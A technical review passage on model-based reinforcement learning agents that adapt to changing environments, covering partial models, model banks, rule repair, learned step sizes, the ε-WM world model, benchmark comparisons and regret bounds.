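*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) describes an agent that can replace part of its model as well as part of its data. The agent groups states by reward, and in the LoCA environments it consistently found three groups: the first target, the second target and everywhere else. One version gives each group its own model and buffer. Another, which needs fewer resources, shares one model but gives each group its own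 reward head. When a classifier flags an abnormal reward, the agent deletes the data for that group and retrains only the group's model or head, so surprise determines where to revise as well as when.

The versions with separate models and separate heads both adapted much faster than LoFo in the mountain-car task and the grid world, and the version with separate heads also did so in two variants of the arm task. Separate models took three times the memory and computing time of an ordinary agent, while separate heads took about the same.

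The partial models also passed a harder test, in which the zone around the first target became slippery as its reward fell. This is limited evidence that they can adapt to changed dynamics. The version that freezes everything except one reward head after the change can't have learned that the zone was slippery. It could pass because an agent outside the zone should now go to the second target whether or not the zone is slippery. The grouping also depends on rewards, so a slippery floor with unchanged rewards might not trigger the classifier.

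A corrected model doesn't guarantee a correct policy either. Wan and colleagues tested three agents that stored their models as tables, so forgetting wasn't a problem. All three did equally well before the change, but only one adapted to it. That agent predicted one step ahead and updated the values of randomly chosen states. Another updated only the value of the state it was in, so what it learned about the first target didn't change the values of states elsewhere. The third predicted two steps ahead, and those predictions still reflected its old policy. A gate that revises the right part of the model would do little to help an agent that plans in either of these two ways.

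### Old worlds that come back

Flushing and local forgetting both delete knowledge that might be useful again. A robot that carries a heavy load every morning would have to relearn how to walk with the load each day. A model bank avoids this by keeping what the agent learned in each context.

MBCD, the 2021 system described earlier, also stores a buffer and a policy for each context, and loads the policy along with the model when a known context returns. When its test signals a new context, MBCD creates untrained networks and an empty buffer, and starts the new policy as a copy of the current one. In both cases it deletes the simulated experience from the previous model, so that the policy for one context doesn't train on another's dynamics.

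Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on the half-cheetah in contexts that included a faulty joint, a headwind and a new target speed. They compared it with an agent that learns in nearly the same way but has only one model and one policy. Both agents' rewards dropped temporarily when they first met a new context, because the single-model agent's old knowledge interfered and MBCD's new model was still untrained. MBCD's advantage appeared after about 160,000 steps, when familiar contexts began to return. It recognized them and performed near its best almost at once, while the other agent had learned a compromise between contexts and had to keep readjusting.

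In another test, the context changed every 25 steps after an initial training period. MBCD's total reward stayed close to that of an ideal agent that had the best policy for every context and detected each change immediately. In a simple maze with moving walls and a moving hidden goal, MBCD's reward stayed high throughout the changes, while the single-model agent and a model-free agent did poorly.

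However, MBCD trains the model for each new context from scratch. The change in target speed affected only the reward, but MBCD's networks predict the next state and the reward together, so the new model had to relearn the half-cheetah's mechanics as well as the new reward. MBCD avoided this relearning under the headwind because it treated the headwind as part of the default context. Raising the minimum change that counts as a new context would avoid more relearning, but each model would then have to average over a wider range of conditions.

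Yang intended reinitialising to be the equivalent of MBCD's response inside a single deep world model. But no earlier context returns in Yang's experiments, so they measure the drawback of starting a new model without the benefit of having stored the old one. They show that recovery is slower from random weights than after flushing. A bank of models could instead copy the current model and train the copy on new data, which would combine flushing's faster recovery with the option of returning to the old model. Neither Yang nor Alegre and colleagues tested this.

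### Repairing single rules

In a neural network, one weight affects many predictions, so it is difficult to learn a local change without side effects. A model made of explicit rules doesn't have this problem. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) presents WorldCloner, which combines a rule-based world model with a neural policy. Each rule maps a range of states and an action to the resulting change.

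Suppose one rule covers moving forward in cells 1 to 10 of a corridor, and the agent finds that it can no longer move forward from cell 6. WorldCloner splits the rule into one for cells 1 to 5 and one for cells 7 to 10, and adds a new rule for cell 6. If the agent later finds that it can't move forward from cell 7 either, WorldCloner can widen the new rule to include that cell. When an observation matches an existing rule, the rules stay the same. Each repair requires only one observation and no stored experience. The agent then uses the repaired rules to simulate the changed world and retrain its policy.

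*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) reports mixed results from three runs in grid worlds. When a door began to need a different key, DreamerV2 adapted before WorldCloner. When lava became harmful, the two adapted at the same time. When lava became safe and opened a shortcut, WorldCloner adapted but DreamerV2 never found the new route. Fixing its model after one observation didn't make WorldCloner consistently faster than DreamerV2, probably because its neural policy still had to learn from the repaired model.

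Repairing a rule after a single observation also leaves no time to tell a lasting change from a sensor fault, so one bad reading can add a false exception to a good rule. The method suits only local changes. If gravity doubled, nearly every rule about movement would be wrong, and WorldCloner would have to patch them one range at a time.

The world model in *PatchWorld* (2026) is a computer program, which a language model rewrites after seeing up to 16 failed predictions. PatchWorld accepts the new version only if it predicts a larger set of recorded experience better than the old one did. This check rejects patches that fix the failed predictions but break others. After a real change, however, it could also reject a correct patch, because the patch would disagree with records from the old world. An agent in a changing world would therefore have to decide which records are outdated and remove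 them before using the check.

A rule can also become obsolete without anything new happening. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) tests an agent that explores simulated business software with 25 hidden rules. Without telling the agent, the experimenters change one rule, later add another, and finally switch off the rule that recalculates an item's total from its quantity and unit cost. The agent's behavioural evidence of this last change is that the total no longer updates, while all its earlier experience supports the rule it should now drop.

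### Choosing a response

The evidence suggests a rough order of checks. An agent with a model bank should first check whether a stored model predicts the new data well, because switching is quick and loses nothing. If none does, the agent should check where the errors occur. When they are confined to certain places, actions or rewards, it should replace old data only there, since LoCA shows that flushing all old data can destroy correct knowledge about everything else. When errors appear everywhere, the response depends on how severe the change is. For the one walker that Yang tested, flushing became better than doing nothing somewhere between a 50% and a 100% increase in gravity. No experiment here shows where this threshold lies for other robots or other kinds of change.

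Reinitialising has the weakest support of the five responses. It never beat flushing in Yang's results, although it might still help if long training has left a network unable to learn well.

If the agent can't tell whether the old environment will return, it can archive old experience instead of deleting it. It could also postpone the choice by training two copies of its model, one on all the data and one on only the new data, and keeping whichever predicts better. This doubles the training compute, and the result depends on the test data. In the LoCA environments, a copy trained only on new data would predict the small zone very well and would score better on any test there, even though it had forgotten the second target. The agent would also have to test both copies on old records from places where it has no sign of a change, though some of those records may be out of date too.

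## Can an agent learn how fast to update its model?

The step size, or learning rate, sets how far each new error moves the model's weights, and in most systems a programmer chooses it. With a large step size, a walking robot's model adapts to a weakened motor within a few strides, but it also changes after every stumble. A small step size reduces the effect of stumbles but makes the model slower to adapt to the motor. The best value depends on how noisy the robot's measurements are and how its world changes, and the robot could learn about both from experience.

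### A step size for every weight

Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, introduced an algorithm for this called Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD). It works with a linear predictor, which multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. Each weight has its own step size α_i, and IDBD stores the logarithm β_i so that the step size always stays positive. When the true value y arrives, IDBD makes these updates in order:

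1. δ = y − Σ w_i x_i
2. β_i ← β_i + θ δ x_i h_i
3. α_i ← exp(β_i)
4. w_i ← w_i + α_i δ x_i
5. h_i ← h_i · max(0, 1 − α_i x_i²) + α_i δ x_i

Here δ is the prediction error, θ is a small constant, and h_i is a fading sum of the recent changes to w_i. *Step-size Adaptation for TD(λ)* (Javed, 2021) lists the corresponding steps for TIDBD, an extension to reinforcement learning. These steps reduce to the ones above when the agent predicts only the next reward.

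Line 2 adjusts the step size. The sign of δx_i is the direction in which the latest error pushes the weight, and the sign of h_i is the direction in which the weight has recently been moving. If the signs match, the earlier steps were too small, since larger ones would already have removed part of the present error, so IDBD raises the step size. If they differ, the weight has overshot, and IDBD lowers the step size. Learning therefore speeds up when successive errors push the weight in the same direction and slows down when that direction keeps changing.

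Sutton derives the rule as gradient descent on the step sizes. If we ignore the effect of β_i on the other weights, the derivative of ½δ² with respect to β_i is −δx_i ∂w_i/∂β_i. The running value h_i estimates ∂w_i/∂β_i, and differentiating line 4 gives line 5.

Suppose the robot uses a single weight, whose input is always 1, to predict how far its strides fall short. The step size starts at 0.1, and θ is 0.01. Then a motor weakens, and every stride falls 5 cm short. Without noise, the errors are 5, 4.5, 4.0 and so on, all positive, and the step size reaches 0.14 by the tenth stride. If instead a loose cable causes a single reading of 5 cm and the next strides are normal, the second error is −0.5 and the step size starts to fall.

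In both cases the first surprising stride leaves the step size unchanged, because h is still zero. The Bayesian adaptation rate could jump from almost zero to almost one on such a stride. IDBD instead learns a suitable rate for each input over many observations. A robot could learn a high rate for the effect of floor friction, which keeps changing, and a low one for the effect of leg length, which doesn't. Sutton shows that, on particular drifting tasks, IDBD finds the optimal rates and outperforms the same linear rule without learned step sizes.

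The constant θ is IDBD's only free parameter, and someone still has to choose it to suit the scale of the errors. If the robot in the example measured its strides in millimetres, the product δh would be a hundred times larger, and with the same θ the step size would jump from 0.1 to 0.95 on the second stride.

### Step sizes in deep reinforcement learning

Researchers usually train neural networks with optimizers such as Adam, which also gives each weight its own step size. Adam sets these step sizes using the magnitudes of recent gradients, but does not measure whether larger steps would have reduced the error. *MetaOptimize* (2024), a general framework for adjusting step sizes and similar settings during training, is closer to Sutton's idea and includes IDBD as a special case.

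Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn from each observation as it arrives, without a replay buffer. Such an agent can keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of how much each weight contributed to recent predictions, so that an unexpected reward also corrects predictions from several steps earlier. The obvious way to use a changing step size is to multiply the whole update by its current value. Elelimy and White show that this no longer matches the update the agent would make if it could wait for all the later rewards. To keep the match, the step size has to go inside the trace:

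z_t = γλ z_{t−1} + α_t ∇v(s_t), then w ← w + δ_t z_t.

Here z is the trace, v(s_t) is the predicted value of the current state, and γλ sets how quickly the trace fades. Suppose γλ is 0.9 and a weight's step size rises from 0.1 to 0.5 just after the weight contributes to a prediction. If the next error is 1, the obvious method changes the weight by 0.45 because of that earlier prediction, while the correct one changes it by 0.09.

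Adam's step sizes can't go inside the trace, because they depend on errors the agent doesn't fully know until later rewards arrive. A step size set by surprise about those same rewards would probably have the same problem. Elelimy and White propose an optimizer, Function-Space Distance (FSD), that limits how far each update moves the network's outputs. It did better than plain gradient descent and than Adam applied in the obvious way. In most of the simulated robot tasks, agents using FSD matched or beat PPO, a standard method that stores experience in a buffer. These agents learn values and policies, and Elelimy and White don't test FSD on world models.

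### The Kalman gain

IDBD works out its rates from past errors, while the Kalman filter, a standard tool in engineering, calculates a rate from assumptions about noise. Let P be the variance of the agent's current estimate, which says how unsure the agent is, and let r be the variance of the measurement noise. The filter moves the estimate by a fraction K of each error, where

K = P / (P + r).

With P at 1, this gain is 0.5 when r is 1 and 0.1 when r is 9. The filter then updates its uncertainty to (1 − K)P + q, where q is the variance added by drift in the true value before the next measurement. If q is zero, the gain shrinks towards zero as evidence builds up, as it does in an ordinary average. With r at 1, the gain settles at about 0.095 when q is 0.01 and about 0.62 when q is 1.

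The formula for the gain K doesn't include the size of the error, so the filter can calculate K before the measurement arrives. It corrects the estimate by the same fraction of the error whether a stride falls 1 cm or 5 cm short. This suits steady drift, but after a sudden fault, a robot with a gain of 0.095 would need about 23 strides to absorb 90% of the change. The plain Kalman filter therefore weighs each error by uncertainty and noise but has no gate that responds to surprise. Such a gate would have to change P, q or r when the errors become unusual.

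### Practising adaptation in advance

Meta-learning is another way to set the rate. A designer trains a model on many variations of a world so that it adapts well to the next one. In 2019, Anusha Nagabandi and colleagues applied this idea to robot world models in three methods, GrBAL, ReBAL and MOLe. In *ε-WM* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues retrained all three and measured how they adapt.

GrBAL (gradient-based adaptive learner) looks for starting weights from which a small amount of training is enough. In the retrained version, it minimizes

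L_next(w − η ∇L_recent(w)),

where w is the vector of starting weights, L_recent is the prediction error on 16 consecutive transitions, and L_next is the error on the following 16. The formula scores the weights by how well they predict after one gradient step, so training favours weights that are easy to correct. Someone still has to choose the step size η. Zhang and colleagues chose it separately for each of their six datasets, and the selected values ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1. A good starting point evidently doesn't settle how fast to move away from it.

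ReBAL (recurrence-based adaptive learner) takes no gradient steps after training. It is a recurrent network, and its trained weights determine how its internal state changes with each new observation, so the network itself serves as the update rule. MOLe (meta-learning for online learning) starts from weights trained in the same way as GrBAL's and keeps adjusting them with gradient steps. It also maintains a mixture of models and adds one when the agent encounters a new situation, much like the model banks described earlier.

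All three learn from one-step predictions, but a planner needs predictions many steps ahead, with no observations in between. ReBAL then has to update its internal state from its own predictions, which its training never required. Zhang and colleagues measured how much adaptation helped by comparing each model's errors with adaptation on and off. Between 20 and 30 steps after a lasting change, adaptation removed 38–69% of ReBAL's error on the first predicted step but only 1–9% on the fortieth.

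MOLe's adjusted weights stay the same while it predicts, so its adaptation still removed 27–33% of the error on the fortieth predicted step. But MOLe adapted slowly. In the first four steps after a change, its adaptation removed 14% of the error on the first predicted step for a simulated robot arm and none for a one-legged hopping robot. ReBAL adapted faster but lost its correction during long predictions.

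### Fast and slow memories in ε-WM

Zhang and colleagues designed ε-WM to adapt quickly and also keep its corrections. It reads the last 64 transitions, which cover 3.2 seconds, and then predicts the next 40 states from a given list of actions. It contains three experts, and each is built around a small base network that ε-WM never changes after training. While ε-WM reads the recent transitions, expert k predicts

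s_k = z + G_k(z, a) + fast correction,

where z is the current state, a is the action, and G_k is the base network, which predicts the change in state. The difference between the next observed state and s_k is the expert's error, ε_k. These errors update three kinds of memory, and no network weights change.

The first is the fast state F:

F ← 0.8 F + 0.2 tanh(U(…, ε_k) − U(…, 0)).

U is a trained network that takes the error, the state, the action and the current memories as input. Its output for an error of zero is subtracted, so a perfect prediction adds nothing to F, which then simply decays. F halves in about three steps, and about 0.01% is left after 40. Another network turns F into the fast correction.

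The second is the slow state c, which uses a version of the Kalman gain. For a one-dimensional robot and a single component of c, the updates are:

- S = P J² + r
- g = P / S
- c ← tanh(c + g J (ε_k − b))
- P ← (1 − g J²) P + 0.01

J is how strongly this component should show up in the error, b is the error expected even without it, and r is the noise. Trained networks compute all three from the state, the action and the fast state. P starts at 1, and if J is 1, the gain g is P/(P + r), as before. The network that computes r could learn, for example, that errors are usually noisy when a foot hits the ground. Because the fast state is one of its inputs, recent errors can also change the gain, which can't happen in the plain Kalman filter.

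The update of c also deliberately differs from a Kalman filter's, which would subtract from each error the part that c already explains and would settle on an estimate. ε-WM doesn't subtract that part, and it leaves the slow correction out of its predictions while it is still reading observations. A lasting error therefore pushes c in the same direction at every step, whereas a single impact pushes it once. The tanh keeps c between −1 and 1, but also shrinks it slightly toward zero at each update. Without further errors, a value of 0.4 would fall to about 0.17 over 40 updates.

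The last memory, q, shifts weight between the experts. Their weights are

p = softmax(τ R(z, a) + 0.5 log q),

where softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, R is a trained router that scores the experts for the current state and action, and τ is a scale factor. After each transition,

q ← softmax(log p + tanh(U_q(…, errors) − U_q(…, 0))).

U_q is another trained network whose input includes the errors of all three experts. The tanh limits each score's shift to less than 1 in either direction, so a single observation can change the ratio between two experts' weights by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. Bayes' rule has no such limit, so one extreme observation could move nearly all the weight to one expert.

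When ε-WM predicts ahead, it holds q and the slow states fixed and lets the fast states decay. Each expert adds both corrections to its own predictions and feeds the result back to itself. ε-WM outputs the weighted average of the experts' corrected predictions.

Zhang and colleagues first train the router and the base networks to predict stretches of five steps, then freeze them. In a second stage, they train the networks that update and read the memories on whole windows of 64 observed and 40 predicted steps. The loss in this stage counts only the predicted steps, so these networks learn whatever response to past errors makes later predictions accurate.

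A single error isn't enough to tell whether its cause will last, but this training can teach the networks which patterns of error usually come from lasting changes. For the robot arms and the hopping robot, the training data mix lasting changes in load, friction and motor strength with disturbances of 1 to 12 steps. A designer using the Bayesian formulas would have to supply the same knowledge by setting separate probabilities for outliers and lasting changes.

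### Which memory acts when

Zhang and colleagues examined 1,586 lasting changes in five simulated datasets, switching off one memory at a time. The second column of this table shows how long each memory took to reach half its later effect. The other columns show how much of the error each memory removed 20 to 30 steps after the change, as a range over the datasets.

| Memory | Steps to half effect | Error removed, 1 step ahead | Error removed, 40 steps ahead |
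|---|---|---|---|
| Fast correction | 1 | 5–41% | At most 2% |
| Expert weights | 3 | 27–37% | 7–26% |
| Slow correction | 7 | At most 7% | 18–35% |

As designed, the fast correction handles the near future and the slow correction handles the more distant future. Just after a change, however, the slow correction makes next-state predictions worse because the slow state still fits the old world. In the first four steps, ε-WM predicted the next state about 5% better with the slow correction switched off.

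The slow correction works at long range because ε-WM holds its memories fixed while it predicts. When all its memories worked normally, they removed 33% of the error on the fortieth step, compared with 4% when Zhang and colleagues made the slow state and the expert weights decay at the same rate as the fast state.

Another test compared lasting changes with brief disturbances in the two robot arms and the hopping robot. The fast state reacted to both. Its first update was 2.6 to 3.3 times its usual size after a lasting change and 2.3 to 2.7 times after a disturbance. The slow state reacted only to lasting changes. Over the four updates after a lasting change, it moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far as over the four before, compared with 0.9 to 1.0 times after a disturbance.

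The sudden impacts are the best evidence that this isn't just a response to the size of the error. An impact raised the prediction error 1.6 to 9.7 times as much as a lasting change did, but four steps later it had moved the expert weights only 0.17 to 0.32 times as far. A gate with a threshold on the size of a single error would have reacted more readily to the impacts than to the lasting changes.

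The corrections also went to roughly the right part of the robot, although ε-WM was never given the identity of the failed joint. In the half-cheetah simulation, one leg joint at a time lost all its power. Before the failure reached the model's observations, 9% of the fast correction's effect fell on the joint that was about to fail, compared with 12% under an even spread. Eight steps after the failure, that joint's share was 51%.

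Finally, when Zhang and colleagues delayed the errors by four steps, the average prediction error rose by 8–59%, depending on the dataset. When they replaced the errors with those from another recording, it rose by 23–149%. The memories evidently depend on current errors from the robot's own situation.

### What the ablations show

Switching off part of a trained model can exaggerate the part's importance, because the rest learned to work with it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also retrained ε-WM without each of several components in turn, keeping the total number of weights about the same. The table gives the increase in average prediction error.

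| Change before retraining | Half-cheetah, failing joints | Half-cheetah, changing gravity, damping and mass | Panda arm | UR5e arm | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slow correction | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 8.6% |
| No fast correction | 6.6% | 3.1% | 21.0% | 20.0% | 9.3% |
| Memories receive no errors | 15.2% | 5.1% | 42.8% | 38.8% | 35.3% |
| Scale factor τ fixed at 1 | 13.2% | 9.0% | 33.9% | 51.3% | 12.9% |

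Removing the errors does much more harm than removing either correction, so adaptation to errors clearly matters. The case for two timescales is weaker. When the model is retrained without the slow correction, it can partly compensate, and its average error rises by less than 9%. The effect is larger at long range, where the retrained model is 6–23% worse on the fortieth step.

The last row concerns τ, a setting that has nothing to do with surprise. Zhang and colleagues normally choose τ using separate validation data, and their chosen values, between 0.05 and 0.3, make the three experts' weights more even. Fixing τ at 1 did more harm than removing the slow correction in every dataset, and more than removing the fast correction too. Some of ε-WM's accuracy therefore comes from averaging its experts well. ε-WM had a lower average error than all ten models it was compared with, but that comparison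 alone can't show how much of the lead is due to fast and slow memories.

### Nothing is permanently learned

ε-WM resets all its memories before it reads each window of 64 transitions. The fast and slow states return to zero, the routing memory q becomes uniform, and P returns to 1. The base networks never change. ε-WM therefore learns nothing permanently after training. If a motor stayed weak for a month, ε-WM would have to infer the weakness again from the last 3.2 seconds every time it made a prediction. "Slow" in its design means slow compared with a fifth of a second.

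This also means ε-WM can use only evidence from those 3.2 seconds. If a robot with a damaged elbow moves only its wrist for five seconds, the window will contain little sign of the damage, and the first prediction about the elbow will probably be the one for a healthy arm. An agent that had changed its weights, or stored a model of the damaged arm, wouldn't have this problem.

The reset also has advantages. A false reaction to a disturbance disappears once the disturbance leaves the window, and the model can't forget what it learned in training. ε-WM also can't come to treat gradual wear as normal, as a detector with a rolling baseline can, because it always compares the robot with fixed base networks. After enough wear, however, the robot may no longer resemble anything in the training data.

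### Learned gates and hand-set thresholds

*DINO-Explorer* (Jin, Lessa et al., 2026) describes an underwater robot that uses fixed settings. A pretrained network turns each video frame into a code, and a small world model predicts the next code. Surprise is the squared error between the predicted and actual codes plus half their cosine distance, which penalizes errors in direction. The model trains on this surprise after every frame with a learning rate of 0.001, whatever the frame shows. A separate rule flags an event when smoothed surprise peaks above its recent mean by a chosen number of standard deviations.

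This hand-set rule treats surprise as a single number and needs several settings, including the length of the recent window and the minimum time between events. The robot's own movement was a common cause of false positives, so Jin and colleagues gave the world model an estimate of that movement as an extra input, which removed 45.5% of them. In ε-WM, the update networks receive the whole error along with the robot's state and action, so they can learn to respond differently to errors of the same size.

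But the threshold is easy to adjust. An operator with little bandwidth can raise it to receive fewer reports, and Jin and colleagues tested a range of values to show the trade-off. CUSUM's threshold also has a proven limit on false alarms when the method's assumptions hold. ε-WM has no comparable control or guarantee, and its decay of 0.8 and drift variance of 0.01 are also set by hand. A cut-off calculated from the training data limits the size of the errors that reach its fast state and expert weights.

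A learned gate also depends on the range of conditions it was trained on. In one half-cheetah dataset, the training data scaled gravity, joint damping and body mass by factors from about 0.3 to 3.4. Zhang and colleagues then tested all the models with at least one factor outside that range, down to 0.2 or up to 5.1. GrBAL's error went from about 1.7 times ε-WM's on the ordinary test set to 2.6 times, and MOLe's went from 1.5 times to more than a thousand times. MOLe's average was probably that high because a few predictions diverged to enormous values. ReBAL did best of the three. Its error went from 1.2 times ε-WM's to 1.06 times, and the remaining difference was within the statistical uncertainty.

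ε-WM therefore lost most of its lead over ReBAL when the changes became more extreme. These ratios don't show how much ε-WM's own error grew, and the test went only moderately beyond the training range. It also used the same three kinds of change. A new kind of disturbance might be a harder test. The longest pulses in the training data last 12 steps, or 0.6 seconds, so a gust of wind that pushed a robot for two seconds could look like a lasting change to ε-WM.

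Some systems limit this dependence by adapting only a small part of the model. Levy and colleagues (2025) use meta-learned online adaptation for off-road driving, where the ground can change suddenly. Zhang and colleagues group this system with methods that update only the last, linear layer of a network, by least squares or by rules similar to the Kalman filter's. Neural-Fly, a 2022 system for flying drones in strong wind, belongs to the same group. In such a model, the earlier layers turn the state and action into features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. Predictions are therefore linear in the weights that change, which is the setting Sutton designed IDBD for. The features then limit what the model can learn, because no choice of final weights can describe an effect of deep mud that the features don't capture.

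IDBD keeps learning its rates for as long as the agent runs, so it can adjust to conditions no designer expected, but only over many observations. ε-WM can respond within a few steps, but how it responds is fixed after training. A simple hand-set test could cover part of this gap by monitoring the error that remains after ε-WM corrects itself. If that error stayed high for several seconds on familiar ground, the change would probably be outside what the model was trained on, and the agent could start retraining the base networks. Zhang and colleagues don't test this combination.

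## How well do these methods work in changing environments?

Researchers have mostly tested these methods separately, on tasks they chose themselves, so the results are hard to compare. The closest thing to a common test is a 2026 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues compared ε-WM with ten other models.

### Eleven models on the same data

All the models do the task ε-WM was designed for, predicting 40 steps ahead from the last 64 transitions and the next actions. Five of the six datasets are the simulated ones from the previous section. The half-cheetah changes every 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues built the arm and hopping-robot data themselves. The sixth dataset contains real flights by a small aircraft, some with an engine or control-surface failure.

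Every neural model has about 700,000 weights. The table gives the squared prediction error on three of the datasets, averaged over short and long predictions and over five training runs. Always guessing the average state would give an error of about 1.

| Model | Half-cheetah, failing joints | Half-cheetah, changing gravity, damping and mass | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-WM | 0.124 | 0.208 | 0.050 |
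| ReBAL | 0.166 | 0.249 | 0.087 |
| MOLe | 0.204 | 0.320 | 0.075 |
| GrBAL | 0.210 | 0.352 | 0.082 |
| MBCD | 0.245 | 0.365 | 0.111 |
| MTS3 (a fast and a slow latent state) | 0.208 | 0.274 | 0.080 |
| DreamerV3-style model | 0.197 | 0.372 | 0.145 |
| Plain network, current state and action only | 0.195 | 0.279 | 0.095 |

ε-WM had the lowest error in every training run on all five simulated datasets. Its error was 16–34% lower than that of the next-best method, which was ReBAL on both half-cheetah datasets and one arm dataset, and MOLe on the other arm dataset and the hopping robot dataset.

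The plain network takes no history as input, so it can't adapt. It still beat GrBAL, MOLe and MBCD on both half-cheetah datasets. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues trained it on 40-step predictions with the same loss as ε-WM, whereas those three and ReBAL learn from one-step predictions. Some of ε-WM's lead over its strongest rivals may therefore come from training on the task that the test measures, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their comparison applies only to ReBAL and MOLe with their original training. Retraining both on 40-step predictions would show how much of the lead comes from this difference. ε-WM's lead over the plain network, 36%, 25% and 48% on the three datasets in the table, is better evidence for adaptation.

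The test also put MBCD at a disadvantage. MBCD had to split a budget of 700,000 weights among up to four models of five networks each, so each network got about a twentieth of the total. Five different joints can fail in the half-cheetah dataset, but the bank could hold only four models. On each robot arm, one of MBCD's five training runs diverged, which raised its average error on one arm to 1.95. A model bank with more memory might have done much better, although a robot with limited memory would face the same constraint.

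The aircraft data are the only real recordings. Zhang and colleagues gave the models the autopilot's commands instead of the recorded control outputs, because those outputs freeze when something fails and would have revealed the failure. ε-WM's error was 13% lower than that of MOLe, the next best model, and it was lower in all four training runs, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. The test data came from only 14 flights. Zhang and colleagues dropped a fifth training run for all models because ε-WM's first stage of training never passed a check that all its experts were in use.

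The arm and hopping-robot data include six kinds of sequence, among them a single lasting change, alternation between two settings, and slow drift. ε-WM outperformed the next-best method by 21–35% on every kind. But each sequence lasts only 15 seconds, and the "slow drift" is a series of small steps within that time. The alternating sequences also don't test long-term memory, because ε-WM resets its memories before each window. They show only that ε-WM can identify a familiar setting again from recent errors.

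None of the models gathers new experience and retrains on it during the test, so the comparison leaves out methods like CAWM that do.

### From prediction to control

Zhang and colleagues also ran one control task, in which a half-cheetah had to run forward for 12 seconds while one leg joint had no power. The fault moved to a different joint twice. Every model used the same form of model predictive control. At each step, the planner sampled 500 sequences of 30 actions, kept the 50 with the best predicted results, and sampled again around those, for five rounds in all.

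ε-WM earned an average return of 93.1. MOLe came second with 79.3, followed by ReBAL with 71.2 and the plain network with 67.9. MBCD and MTS3 ended slightly below zero. The ranking is less certain than the one for prediction, because the 95% intervals for six of ε-WM's ten leads include zero.

Across the eleven models, more accurate predictions tended to go with higher returns (rank correlation 0.75), but there were large exceptions. MTS3 and MOLe had almost the same prediction error on this robot (0.208 and 0.204), yet their returns differed by 91. One possible reason is that a planner searches for actions with good predicted results, so it tends to find actions whose results the model overestimates, and recorded data may contain few of these. The prediction error also covers every joint angle and speed, while the planner uses only the predicted forward speed and the penalty on the actions.

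The team that designed ε-WM also chose the tests and produced these results. All the control evidence is from one simulated robot with one kind of fault.

### What theory guarantees

For some simpler worlds, theorists can put an upper limit on how much reward an agent loses to change. They measure the loss as regret, which in a changing world can be written as

regret = Σ_t (ρ*(t) − E[r_t]).

The sum runs over all time steps. E[r_t] is the agent's expected reward at step t, and ρ*(t) is the best average reward per step that any policy could earn if the world stayed as it is at step t. For a robot that carries a load on some days, the benchmark is the best loaded gait on those days and the best unloaded gait on the others. Researchers often call a comparison with a changing benchmark *dynamic regret*, although some use the name for a comparison with the best single policy over the whole period.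 Comparing with a single policy is more lenient, because one gait used on both kinds of day may be poor on each.

*Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* gives a guarantee for the stricter kind. It assumes a *piecewise-stationary* world, which changes abruptly at unknown times and stays fixed in between. The method adds a Bayesian change-point detector to UCRL2, an algorithm that explores by being optimistic about whatever it is still unsure of. Up to a constant factor, its regret after T steps is at most

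D N √(A T K log(T/δ)) + K log(K/δ) / KL_min.

N is the number of states, A the number of actions, K the number of changes, and δ a small permitted probability of error. D is the *diameter*, the expected number of steps the best policy needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. KL_min is the smallest KL divergence between the transition probabilities before and after a change. If K stays fixed, the bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step approaches zero.

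Even in a small world, the regret bound can take millions of steps to become informative. Suppose a world has 10 states, four actions, a diameter of 10 and five changes, with δ and KL_min both at 0.01, and treat the unknown constant factor as 1. After a million steps, the bound's first term is about 1.9 million and its second about 3,100. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no agent's regret could exceed one million by then, and the bound becomes informative only after about four million steps. The bound covers the worst case, so the algorithm may do far better in practice, and the paper reports that it beat earlier methods in a range of synthetic environments.

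The first term reflects the learning required in each new world, and the second reflects the time needed to detect changes. In this example, detection makes up less than 0.2% of the bound, so detecting changes faster would barely lower it. Learning faster, or reusing what the agent learned earlier, could matter much more. But K counts every change, including a return to an earlier world, so the bound is no lower when the agent has been in a world before.

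The paper also proves a lower bound on detection delay. If the probability of a false alarm before the change is at most δ, and the agent has seen enough of the old world, the expected delay is at least about log(1/δ) divided by the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old. The delay of the CUSUM test has the same form. Suppose a door that used to open on 90% of attempts now opens on 50%. The divergence is 0.51 nats, so with δ at 0.001 an agent needs at least 13 or 14 attempts on average to detect the change. Because the delay is measured in attempts, an agent that seldom uses the door would take much longer.

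Several assumptions limit how the guarantee applies to robots. The number of states must be finite, and changes must not depend on what the agent does, which excludes joints that wear out because of the robot's own gait. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out a robot that can fall over and never get up. Gradual drift formally counts as a change at every step, but then K equals T and the bound always exceeds the largest possible regret.

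### Long sequences of tasks

The tests described so far give the agent one task in a changing environment. In another common test, the agent learns a series of different tasks, and the experimenters check how well it still performs the earlier ones. Besides catastrophic forgetting, the agent may develop *loss of plasticity*, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. Reducing one problem can worsen the other, because preserving a network's old knowledge limits how much it can change.

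*ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi et al., 2026) reduces forgetting by changing only what DreamerV3 keeps in memory. It splits the replay buffer into two equal parts. The first holds the most recent experience, and the second holds a random sample of everything the agent has seen, in pieces of 512 steps. Each new piece gets a random number, and when the second part is full, it keeps the pieces with the highest numbers, so every piece is equally likely to be kept, regardless of age. Each training batch comes from one of the two parts, chosen by a coin toss.

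ARROW doesn't measure surprise and has no gate. It replays old experience continually, whether or not anything has changed, and receives no task labels.

Alyahya and colleagues trained ARROW and an ordinary DreamerV3 agent on six Atari games in turn, with equal total memory. Each game lasts 90 training rounds, and DreamerV3's buffer holds about 32, so it has no data from earlier games by a little over a third of the way into a new one. At the end of the sixth game, ARROW still draws about 8% of its training data from each of the first five games and 58% from the sixth.

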